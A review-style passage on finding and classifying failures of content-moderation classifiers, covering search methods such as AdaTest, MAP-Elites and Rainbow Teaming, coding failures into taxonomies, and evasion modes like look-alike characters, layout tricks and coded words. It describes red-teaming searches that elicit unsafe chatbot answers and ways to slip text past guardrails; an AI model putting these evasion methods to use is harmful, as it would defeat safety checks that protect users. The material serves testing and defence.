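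AdaTest also revealed failures that experienced testers had missed. One company's team had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to improve a model that detects tasks in emails. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many new problems, including some with tasks that follow a clause beginning with "while", as in "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck".

Repairs can create new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a model that had labelled neutral sentences about immigration as negative. The retrained model then labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, an error they found in another round of testing. Repeating the search after each repair fixed the chosen topics and almost never broke others, whereas training on CheckList templates often broke other topics.

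The speed figures are for individual failures, not kinds of failure. Testers found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority", "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing" as negative. These belong to three topics in AdaTest, but they may well share one cause, a tendency to treat any mention of hardship or disadvantage as a complaint. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) describes a successor, AdaTest++, that relies more on people to organise what they find and test hypotheses about it.

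### Searching with an archive

Software can also keep a search varied by storing the best case of each kind instead of the best cases overall. The standard method, MAP-Elites, stores them in a grid called an archive. Each axis represents an attribute, such as the style of a text, and each cell holds the most effective text found so far with that combination of attributes.

Suppose testers choose two attributes for a classifier with a threshold of 0.8: the violation (insult or spam) and the style (plain, sarcastic or misspelled). The search starts with "You absolute muppet", which scores 0.83, in the cell for plain insults. A language model rewrites it as "What a towering intellect you are", which scores 0.62 and fills the cell for sarcastic insults. The search discards another sarcastic insult that scores 0.70, because the one it already has scores lower. The classifier catches "You absolute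 mupett", which scores 0.81, but the search keeps it because the cell for misspelled insults was empty. The language model then uses the saved sarcastic insult as a starting point for sarcastic spam, which scores 0.75.

| | Plain | Sarcastic | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Spam | 0.94 | 0.75 | empty |

A search that kept only its best text would be producing variants of the "towering intellect" text. The archive also holds a misspelling that would get through if its score were slightly lower, and an empty cell marking an area nobody has searched yet. As in any search, someone must still check that each text breaks the policy.

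*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to prompts that get unsafe answers from chatbots. Its grid held 100 prompts, one for each combination of ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. At each step, software picked a stored prompt and a target cell, favouring cells with weak prompts. One language model rewrote the prompt to suit the target cell, and another compared the chatbot's answers to the new prompt and the one already in that cell. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on two small Llama models, which are now old. Results were worse when the search ignored its stored prompts or only altered each one within its own cell, so successes of one kind helped it find others.

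But someone has to choose the axes. If nobody lists quotation as a style, quoted insults have no cell of their own, and a search could fill the grid without revealing that the classifier mishandles them. Two failures with different causes can also fall in the same cell, and the search then keeps only the stronger one. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises this limit of one prompt per cell for reducing variety.

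Clustering can replace the fixed grid. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) groups similar prompts automatically and searches within each group. The most toxic chatbot answer it found scored 0.73 on Perspective, compared with 0.47 for a search without groups, and its prompts covered more topics. A follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), also maintains several families of prompts, and its objective is the sum of the best scores from each family. Researchers don't have to list the groups in advance, but they must choose how to measure similarity, and according to the speciation paper, the method helps only when the clusters are coherent. Both projects use Perspective to score toxicity, so some of these answers may be false positives.

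### A direct test of finding new harms

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could fool Perspective, a content classifier, with a type of harm missing from the examples the software started with. They used CivilComments, a collection of forum comments labelled for five types of harm: identity attacks, insults, obscenity, sexually explicit content and threats.

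The researchers held out one type at a time, such as threats, and picked 25 toxic comments without that label as seeds. Each method then generated new comments from the seeds. In symbols, a new comment u from a seed x with label y should meet three conditions:

label(u) = y, f(u) ≠ y and D(u) ⊃ D(x)

The first two conditions define a failure case. D is the set of harm types in a comment, so the third condition requires u to have every type that x has and at least one more. In practice, the researchers checked only whether u contained the held-out type, and they used the language model PaLM 2 to judge this.

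They compared several methods, including these three:

- WordNet replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus.
- Polyjuice uses GPT-2 to make changes such as adding a negation or swapping phrases.
- Discover-Adapt asks PaLM 2 to name kinds of toxicity, such as misogyny or trolling, and then to rewrite the seed to include one of them.

Each table cell gives the percentage of comments that fooled Perspective, the percentage that had the held-out type, and the percentage that did both.

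| Held-out type | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 7.4 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 26.0 / 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 8.1 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 14.1 / 3.5 |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / 0.0 | 35.1 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 18.5 / 3.6 |
| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 13.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 / 1.2 |
| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 13.2 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 14.0 / 2.6 |

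No method exceeded 5.4% on both measures together. For identity attacks, the researchers also tried asking PaLM 2 to explain why a comment was toxic and then disguise it. This fooled Perspective 57.2% of the time, the highest rate for that type, but none of the comments that got through were identity attacks. (The paper's text puts WordNet's success below 10%, but its own table gives 6% to 20%.)

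Fooling the classifier and containing the new type of harm seem to conflict. If they were unrelated, the joint rate, the share of comments that do both, would be roughly the product of the separate rates. For Discover-Adapt on obscenity, that would be 32.4% × 17.6%, or 5.7%, but the actual rate was 1.2%. The joint rate is below the product in all fifteen cells. A comment that clearly contains a new harm may be easier for the classifier to catch.

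The differences between methods are less certain. Each figure is an average over samples of 50 comments, so 5.4% is an average of fewer than three comments per sample. The researchers resampled the comments ten times, but always from the output of the same 25 seeds, so the published spread doesn't show how much the results would change with new seeds.

PaLM 2's labelling errors add more doubt. On comments with known labels, it was right 76% of the time for insults, 79% for threats and 84% to 86% for the other three types. If its error rate was the same for comments with and without threats, it would wrongly label about 21% of harmless comments as threats, which is more than it labelled as threats in any method's output. Its errors were probably less even than that, but WordNet's results are suspicious too. Swapping words for synonyms shouldn't often make a clean comment obscene, yet PaLM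 2 labelled 34% of WordNet's output as obscene. Some seeds may have contained mild obscenity that the original annotators hadn't labelled.

Lal and colleagues also report no human check that the generated comments were still toxic. In one example, a comment containing a swear word became "This is insane, lock up Maryland instead!" Many policies would permit that comment, so a classifier that passed it would be right. The researchers count it as a failure to add a new type of harm, and they acknowledge that the test needs human evaluation. Checking whether the comments were toxic could only lower the success rates, but correcting PaLM 2's errors about harm types could raise or lower the joint rate.

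### New topics and new causes

Although the held-out type was new to the search, the classifier's training data may have contained plenty of threats. More importantly, a classifier can miss a new type of harm for the same reason it misses a known one. Suppose it misses sarcastic insults because it treats sarcastic praise as sincere. If a search then finds a sarcastic threat that gets through for the same reason, Lal and colleagues' measure counts the threat as new. The measure wouldn't count an insult missed because of its spelling as new, even though that insult would show the developers a second weakness.

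The distinction affects how developers fix the classifier. Training on examples of sarcasm might fix the first weakness for both insults and threats, while training on examples of threats might leave it in place. Redwood's results suggest that developers can roughly check for a shared cause by retraining the classifier on one group of failures and seeing whether it still misses the other.

The 5.4% figure comes from older models, and today's models would probably write better candidates. But nobody seems to have repeated the joint test with them. Tava measured the variety of attacks on a chatbot rather than a classifier, and EvoHarmBench measured success within fixed categories.

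The most relevant new evidence comes from a guardrail in commercial use. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the security company Sangfor updates its guardrail. They treat new disguises for familiar harms separately from new harms in ordinary language. They consider automatic detection of disguises unreliable, so a team of people collects examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums.

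For new harms, software gives each conversation x a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, x′))

The sum runs over the ten training examples x′ most similar to x, and cos is an encoder's similarity score for two texts. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, people decide whether it's a new harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise. The score measures only unfamiliarity, so they can't use it to judge whether the guardrail was wrong.

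After people confirm a threat, language models generate training examples, including harmless ones on the same subject. Retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Because people had already confirmed these threats, the result is evidence of fast repair, not of automatic discovery. Ming and colleagues write that they learn of gaps in the harms covered mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling.

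Reading a classifier's full output can also reveal unlisted failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two guardrail models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The researchers suspect that the models were falling back on their earlier training as chat assistants. A test script that expected only "safe" or "unsafe" might have recorded these answers as formatting errors.

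## Grouping single failures into failure modes

After searching for failures and carefully checking the labels, testers might have several hundred comments that the classifier definitely got wrong. To turn these into a taxonomy, they have to decide which failures belong together. They could group the comments by subject or by why the classifier erred, and the two methods give different taxonomies.

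### Grouping by topic and by cause

The table lists eight invented comments that a classifier has flagged. A policy against insults and threats permits all eight, so the flags are false alarms.

| No. | Comment | Topic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Our striker killed it on Saturday." | Football | Violent word, harmless sense |
| 2 | "Fans shouted 'muppet' at the goalkeeper, which was unfair." | Football | Quoted insult |
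| 3 | "The referee is not an idiot." | Football | Negated insult |
| 4 | "Beat the eggs, then punch down the dough." | Cooking | Violent word, harmless sense |
| 5 | "My aunt said 'only a fool adds mint'. That hurt." | Cooking | Quoted insult |
| 6 | "Nobody is stupid for burning rice." | Cooking | Negated insult |
| 7 | "These new office chairs are murder on my back." | Work | Violent word, harmless sense |
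| 8 | "Someone wrote 'clown' on my desk and I'm upset." | Work | Quoted insult |

Grouping by topic gives three comments about football, three about cooking and two about work. A developer might then add harmless football comments to the training data, which could make the classifier more likely to miss abuse in comments about football. Grouping by cause gives three comments that use violent words in a harmless sense, three that quote an insult and two that negate one. These groups suggest more useful training data, such as pairs of comments that quote the same insult, with the writer objecting to it in one and agreeing in the other.

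However, the causes in the table are guesses. All eight comments contain a word that could be alarming in another context, so they could also form a single group called "reacts to single words". Nobody can tell from the comments alone which description is right. Topics are easier to see than causes, which is one reason people tend to group failures by topic. EvoHarmBench, for example, clusters posts by wording and intent, not by why the moderator missed them.

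Misses and false alarms usually need separate categories. *Automated Identification of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Discriminatory Texts* (2023) describes a classifier that made 190 false alarms and 286 misses on 11,007 comments. Two of the researchers read the errors independently and then agreed on four categories of false alarm. They noticed that words such as "woman" and "girl" were common in the false alarms, which suggests a cause. They grouped the misses by the types of discrimination in their labelling scheme, which showed that the classifier missed 56% of the comments labelled "discredit" but did not explain why.

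### Coding by hand

Social scientists call this kind of sorting "coding" and the written list of categories a "codebook". Coders first read a sample of failures and write a short note on each, without a fixed list of categories, until new failures no longer call for new kinds of notes. They then merge the notes into categories. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which studied the mistakes that models make when given text as an image, arrived at seven categories this way. Its guidelines warn against codes that fit only one or two errors.

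Each category then needs an assignment rule. For quoted insults, the rule might be that the writer repeats someone else's insult without endorsing it. Coders also need a rule for cases that fit two categories, such as a comment that quotes an insult and then negates it. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in teams of AI agents, annotators marked every category that applied and then chose one as primary.

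The codebook should include categories for "other" and for labelling errors, as *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) did. That study sorted one model's errors first, then reused the categories for two more models, adding a category only when clearly needed, and ended up with ten. Even after label checks, some supposed failures turn out to be correct verdicts. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) reviewed 100 apparent misses and attributed 65 to misspellings and 25 to implicit racism, ageism or sexism. In another five, the classifier was right, and annotators had labelled the message toxic because of harmless swearing. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) also found inconsistent labels to be one of the main problems in its error analysis.

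Two people should then code the same cases without consulting each other. Raw agreement is easy to calculate but can be high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases the coders agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose they agree on 38 of 50 cases, or 76%, and would agree on 40% by chance. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

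Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), two experienced researchers coded a language model's errors and agreed 68.2% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.11. They marked each code as present or absent, and if most codes are usually absent, two people will often agree by leaving them blank. After the researchers resolved their differences, agreement rose to 96.9% and kappa to 0.91. Those later figures show that they reached a shared view, but not that a newcomer could apply the codebook the same way. To test that, coders would have to revise the rules and then code a fresh batch separately.

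Agreement usually falls as categories get narrower. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the overlap between annotators' labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. Splitting a category is therefore worthwhile only if the parts need different repairs. But clear wording may matter more than the number of categories. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) cites a study in which the clarity and concreteness of the codes predicted GPT-4's performance as a coder better than the size of the codebook did. Coders can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they both blame sarcasm for a miss that an odd spelling caused.

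A short list of failure modes is a sensible start. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) sorts the recurring mistakes of a language model applying a codebook into two kinds, misinterpretation and meta-discussion. In meta-discussion, a speaker mentions a criterion only to question it, but the model treats the criterion as applying. A content classifier might similarly treat a quoted insult as the writer's own. The paper recommends adding subtypes only for mistakes that recur, and working out a new taxonomy for each dataset.

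### Automatic grouping with ProbeLLM

Coding thousands of failures by hand takes too long. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a language model's failures, groups them and writes a description of each group. The system starts with questions from existing tests and has another language model write new ones.

The search grows two trees of questions. In the broad tree, called Macro, the system picks a representative question from each area it has already covered and asks for something on a different topic. In the local tree, called Micro, it makes small changes to one question, such as substituting a name. To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates a score for each branch v below a point u:

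UCB(v | u) = p̂(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

N(u) and N(v) count the tests run so far from u and v, with zero counted as one. The first term, p̂(v), is the share of tests from v that made the model fail. The second term, weighted by β, is larger for branches with few tests. The system extends the branch with the highest score.

The same rule divides the budget between the two trees. Suppose the system has run 16 local variations, eight of which found failures, and four broad explorations, one of which found a failure. With β at 1, local variation scores 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 and broad exploration scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so the next test is a broad exploration. With β at 0.2, the scores are 0.59 and 0.42, so the next test is a local variation.

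To group failures, ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each answer differed from the correct one, then encodes that description together with the question. Encoding only the questions would mostly group the failures by topic. After encoding, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN looks for dense groups and leaves isolated failures out.

Finally, a language model writes a description of each group. It receives a few failures from the centre, usually three, to show the typical error. It also receives failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Without these pairs, the description tends to be too broad. For example, comments 2, 5 and 8 in the table of false alarms might lead to the description "flags any comment with quotation marks". That description is wrong if the classifier passes "My aunt said 'only a cook adds mint'".

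Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 searches on each of five benchmarks. To check the groups, five annotators each looked at sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They also gave the descriptions scores above 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. This is good evidence that the groups make sense to readers, but it doesn't show that each group has a single cause, since the odd one out can also be recognizable by its topic.

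HDBSCAN also left many failures ungrouped, between 32% and 51% across the five models for which the paper gives figures. The evidence is mixed on whether the groups are robust to the algorithm's settings, as the researchers claim. When at least one setting put two failures together, an average of between 55% and 82% of all the settings tested did so, depending on the model. Models with higher error rates had more groups, which the researchers took as a sign of more varied weaknesses. But an algorithm that needs a minimum number of cases per group will tend to find more groups when it has more failures to work with.

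### What would have to change for moderation

ProbeLLM relies on questions with checkable answers, such as facts and short programs. Its question writer can confirm an answer by searching the web or running code. Even so, annotators judged only about 94% of the reference answers correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues leave open-ended questions for future work.

The correct verdict for a content classifier depends on a policy, and no web search or program can settle whether a comment is an insult. People would have to label the new texts, or at least check the ones the classifier seems to get wrong, even when the changes are small. ProbeLLM, by contrast, can look up a new answer after changing a question.

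The description of the error would also need a different source. A wrong answer to a chemistry question often contains a visible mistake, such as the wrong unit. A classifier may output only "permitted", in which case every miss has the same description, "permitted, should be violation". Adding that to each text doesn't help the encoder distinguish the misses, so they cluster by topic again. A reasoning classifier's written explanation could help, though it may not give the real reason for the verdict. A safer source is a small experiment on each failure. If removing the quotation from comment 2 stops the false alarm but replacing "goalkeeper" with "baker" doesn't, testers can record that result and include it in the encoder's input.

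### Grouping by which models fail

Another approach is to group tasks mainly by which models fail on them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) applied this to test questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. The study took 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and recorded how 18 models did on each. Similarity between two tasks depended mostly on whether the same models failed on both, with a weight of 0.9 for these results and 0.1 for the text of the tasks.

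Clustering produced 25 groups with a silhouette of 0.119. For one task, the silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other tasks in its group, and b is the average distance to the tasks in the nearest other group. Averaged over all tasks, a value near 1 means that the groups are compact and well separated, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. So 0.119 is low.

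Saban used a permutation test to check whether the structure could still be real. He kept the groups fixed and shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, which preserved each model's pass rate but removed the shared pattern of failures. The silhouette score averaged −0.085 on the shuffled data, and none of the 1,000 values reached the 0.140 he got when he reran the original clustering.

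That result is weaker than it looks. The algorithm had chosen the groups to fit the original results, so they would almost certainly fit shuffled results worse, even if the original pattern were noise. A fairer test would run the clustering again on each shuffled dataset, but Saban decided against this because of the computation required. Twelve of the 18 models also had no results for three of the six benchmarks, which supplied half of the tasks, and he filled each gap with that model's average.

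The groups were useful for choosing tests. Saban built them from 17 models, then used 50 tasks to estimate where the remaining model was weakest. His estimates correlated with that model's actual ranking of weaknesses at 0.81 when he spread the tasks across the groups and at 0.34 when he picked them at random. But the ranking was of those same groups, which favours a method that samples from every group, and several other methods did better with 500 tasks.

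Moderation teams could do the same by running several classifiers on one set of comments. Wang and Song's four models all misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, and this method would have grouped those cases. It wouldn't have revealed the cause, which for 24 of them was HateCheck's definition of hate. Models may also fail together because they are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found substantial correlation between their errors. Shared architectures and providers partly explained this correlation. Five classifiers built on one base model would therefore provide much less information than five unrelated ones.

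*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) classifies why each answer failed, separating weak reasoning from problems such as formatting or a flawed dataset. This is closer to labelling failures by hand, and it avoids inferring a cause from a pattern of passes and failures.

### Descriptions that exclude near neighbours

A description can fit every case in a group and still be of little use because it also fits cases outside the group. "Misjudges comments that contain an insulting word" fits comments 2, 5 and 8, but also 3 and 6. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which applies ideas from ProbeLLM to AI agents, requires a description to fit every failure in its group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. If it doesn't, the group stays unresolved.

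The system encodes each failure's proposed cause, trigger and correction, and links failures that appear to share a cause. A chain of links can put very different failures in the same group, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C even if A doesn't resemble C. To prevent this, the system checks whether the average similarity within a group exceeds the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. If it doesn't, the system cuts the group's weakest links until the group splits.

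The 961 failures formed 505 groups with this rule and 23 without it, and one of the 23 contained 650 failures. When a language model matched new failures to the group descriptions, a second check confirmed 91.8% of the matches with the rule and 78.0% without it. In a small human evaluation, two annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to 30 failures and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions from other groups.

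But 505 groups for 961 failures averages fewer than two failures per group, and the system allows groups of one. By the definition used for content classifiers, a single failure isn't a failure mode, even if it is described precisely. Anyone adapting the method would have to choose a margin that leaves enough failures in each group to show a pattern, and report how many groups contain only one failure.

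### Testing a proposed mode on new cases

The best way to check a description of a failure is to use it to predict new ones. Huang, Ma and colleagues did this by building new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, data or format. For instance, if an agent had finished a calculation without saving the required report, a new task might ask for a database query whose result must also be saved to a file. They tested 119 explanations, 94 of them on at least three new tasks. The same error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for only 20 of those 94 explanations, and never recurred for 48. Some of those 48 may have correctly explained an error that was too rare to show up again. Even so, a plausible explanation of one failure is a poor guide to whether it will happen again.

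*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system that writes four kinds of new case for each failure mode. Testers can use the same scheme for content classifiers. The table applies it to the description "flags comments that quote an insult in order to object to it".

| Kind | Purpose | New comment | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Same situation, new details | "Someone called our bus driver a muppet. That was unkind." | Permitted |
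| Negative | A correction shouldn't apply here | "Our bus driver is a muppet." | Violation |
| Boundary | One change reverses the right verdict | "Someone called our bus driver a muppet. That was fair." | Violation |
| Stress | Same situation with distractions | The first comment, inside a long complaint about a late bus | Permitted |

If the description is right, the classifier will often flag the positive and stress cases. The negative and boundary cases are contrast cases, which matter most after a repair, because a classifier that has only learned to ignore the word "muppet" will let all four comments through.

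Testers then measure the error rate on the new cases. They can't use the original failures for this, because those were chosen for being misclassified. For the same reason, they shouldn't look at the classifier's verdicts while writing the new cases or drop cases that it gets right. They also need to check the new labels.

Suppose the classifier flags 22 of 40 new comments of the positive kind, or 55%. For comparison, testers could rewrite each comment without the insult, as in "Someone was rude about our bus driver. That was unkind." If the classifier flags only two of these 40, or 5%, the quoted insult is probably the trigger. If it flags 20, the cause is something else, perhaps how it treats any complaint about rudeness. Testers could also write 40 comments that use the same words innocently, as in "We watched the Muppet film again". If the classifier flags half of those as well, it is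 reacting to the word, and the description of the failure mode is too narrow.

Forty cases give only a rough estimate. With 22 errors, the true rate for comments like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. That's enough to show that the mode exists, but not to compare it with another mode at 45%.

### Whether a taxonomy helps a detector

Developers can learn what to repair from a tested failure mode. Operators might also improve a classifier directly by including a taxonomy in its prompt. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues tried this with jailbreaks in *Guarding the Guardrails*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They had students attack a small Italian language model, sorted the attacks by technique and arranged the techniques in a three-level taxonomy. They then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which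 an attack had succeeded and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

GPT-5 detected about two thirds of the attacks without the taxonomy and just over three quarters with it. The taxonomy led it to catch 13 attacks it had previously missed and miss two it had previously caught, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But all 91 conversations were attacks, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. A prompt that made GPT-5 more suspicious could have produced the same improvement, and a long list of attack techniques may well have that effect. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same exercise, so it may help less with attacks from elsewhere.

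The researchers also asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in each conversation. Giving it the taxonomy helped only slightly, and it still missed most of the techniques. Even that small gain is uncertain, because without the taxonomy GPT-5 used its own terms, which the researchers had to match to their categories afterwards. To find out whether the categories themselves help, researchers could add harmless conversations to the test and compare the taxonomy with an equally long warning that doesn't name any techniques.

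## The failure modes reported for text

The table sorts fifteen reported failure modes by likely cause, with mild examples for a policy that forbids personal insults.

| Cause | Failure mode | Definition | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written form | Spelling and spacing | Odd letters or gaps disguise a word | "You absolute mupp et" | Miss |
| Written form | Look-alike characters | A symbol replaces a letter it resembles | "Muppet" with a Greek letter for the "u" | Miss |
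| Written form | Layout | Readers get the message from how the text looks | An insult that stands out visually from a harmless paragraph | Miss |
| Vocabulary | Coded words and slang | A group gives a harmless word a second meaning | "What a teapot", where "teapot" means "fool" | Miss |
| Vocabulary | Emoji | An emoji adds to or changes the meaning | "Here comes the 🤡" | Miss |
| Vocabulary | Ambiguous words | A word is alarming in only some uses | "That joke killed me" | False alarm |
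| Sentence meaning | Negation | A word such as "no" reverses the meaning | "Nobody here is a muppet" | False alarm |
| Sentence meaning | Reference | The insult depends on a word that points back | "Some people are muppets. You're one." | Miss |
| Sentence meaning | Implication and irony | The writer never states the insult | "Only four wrong turns today, well done" | Miss |
| Use and mention | Quotation, counter-speech, reporting | The writer repeats an insult without endorsing it | "He called her a muppet, which was unkind" | False alarm |
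| Speaker and community | Reclaimed slurs | Members of a group use an insult for themselves | "Proud to be a muppet", in a club of that name | False alarm |
| Speaker and community | Dialect | Ordinary features of a dialect raise the score | "She be working late", African American English for "she usually works late" | False alarm |
| Framing | Fiction, professional purpose | A story or a job changes what the text is for | A villain in a novel says "You muppet" | Both |
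| Language mixing | Mixed languages or scripts | The writer combines languages, or writes one in another's script | "Eres un muppet" | Both |
| Several messages | Meaning spread over messages | No single message breaks the rule | "Who's a muppet?", then "Try a mirror" | Miss |

A text can fit more than one row. "Gr8 driving, only four wrong turns" has an odd spelling and an ironic insult. If a classifier still misses the insult when "Great" is spelled normally, the spelling isn't the main problem.

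*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* sorts reported errors into seven modes and attributes them all to one cause, that classifiers judge a message by its words and surface form instead of by what it does. This explains errors on reclaimed slurs and quoted insults well, but it explains layout errors less well, because a classifier that receives only a string of characters has no access to what the reader sees, however well it understands language.

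### Spelling, look-alike characters and layout

Large language models can read most misspellings. Das and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 caught at least 99% of hateful English test cases with swapped letters, missing letters, extra spaces or numbers in place of letters. The model's tendency to flag text probably helped, since it also flagged more than half of the test cases that quoted hate speech to object to it.

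Newer tests support the same conclusion. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested thirteen moderation systems with three older search methods, one of which used look-alike characters. GPT-4o missed about 8% to 10% of the altered messages, but it had also missed up to 11% of the plain ones, depending on the type of harm. Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed 38% of the altered messages and 25% to 55% of the plain ones. The alterations may therefore not have caused most of these misses.

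Changing how the text was set out on the page had a much larger effect. Readers recognised over 86% of the altered harmful messages, while the thirteen systems, which included commercial services and open guardrail models, detected under 1%. These systems work mainly from tokens, which carry little of the visual information that people use.

The detection rate of under 1% counts a message as missed if any of up to three versions got through. With a single version, detection was higher but still below 17% for every type of harm. The study also asked participants to identify the harmful content, and people scrolling past might notice it less often. Neither point is enough to explain so wide a gap. The thirteen systems included none of the leading models of 2026, so their performance on layout is an open question. A site could flag all unusual formatting, but that would also flag poems, tables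 and pictures made of letters.

### Coded words, emoji and ambiguous words

In one direct comparison, coded words caused misses much sooner than odd spellings did. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) started with 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. A researcher altered them in seven ways and at five strengths, beginning with the words that had most influenced GPT-4o's verdict. Seven models then judged the 700 altered sentences.

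For six of the seven models, fewer than three code words were enough to get half of the sentences through. The paper gives two different figures for the seventh, GPT-4o mini. When the researcher instead respelled words with substitute characters, six of the seven models still flagged more than half of the sentences, even at the greatest strength.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the newest models in the test, reached the halfway point soonest, after about 1.7 code words. The researcher chose the code words, so no community had learned them, and a single one reduced GPT-4o mini's success at recovering the original wording to about 40%. If readers couldn't understand a sentence either, a model that let it through was arguably right, so the newest models' results may not be a step backwards. Fillies and colleagues used models to measure understanding and say that the experiment still needs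 human readers. It also covers only one topic in one language.

Real code words spread because people understand them. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) takes its title from Chinese restaurant slang, in which "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like "newspaper eat". The study tested whether several models could detect coded language in online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most but raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B was the most precise, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. These results don't show how well the models enforce a policy, since a coded complaint about food breaks no rule.

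*IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes earlier work with a glossary of 300 dog whistles, phrases with a covert meaning for insiders. Models explained the covert meanings better when the prompt defined what a dog whistle is. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which sorts coded language by how it hides its meaning, warns that vulnerable users also use coded language to protect themselves. A classifier that flags every coded phrase will catch them too. The paper recommends using such detection to support human judgement, not to replace it.

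The emoji evidence is older. In one English test suite, GPT-3.5 caught 98.9% of a set of plainly hateful sentences, but only 63.9% of similar sentences that ended with a cheerful emoji. This failure mode overlaps with irony, because the emoji's tone contradicts the words.

Names of groups are the best-documented ambiguous words, appearing in both abuse and ordinary conversation. In 2024 tests, Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's moderation service 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The service could hardly have been using more than the topic to classify them.

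### Negation, reference, implication and irony

Negation causes fewer errors in English than it once did, but the improvement hasn't reached every language. Das and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 correctly let through 91% of negated hateful statements in English, 41% in Arabic and 34% in Hindi. The models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 did well on HateCheck as a whole, but only in English. GPT-3.5 already handled reference within a short text well, getting at least 97% of those cases right in all eleven languages. All of those cases were hateful, though, so the model's tendency to flag text would have helped here too.

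Implied hate remains much harder for classifiers to detect. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements that imply hate without using slurs.

| Service | Implied hate missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% |

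The paper reports that the fifth service, from OpenAI, missed 33.2% of hateful statements and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Those figures don't match its reported accuracy of 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54%. Google's service flagged harmless statements about as often as hateful ones, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it understood implication. On a second dataset, made up of posts by real people, the five services missed between 22% and 55% of the hateful posts.

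"Implicit hate" also covers several kinds of post. In Latent Hatred, a dataset described in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), 24% of the implicit posts are classed as white grievance, 20% as incitement, 18% as stereotypes and 13% as irony. A classifier could miss every ironic post and still catch 87% of the implicit posts.

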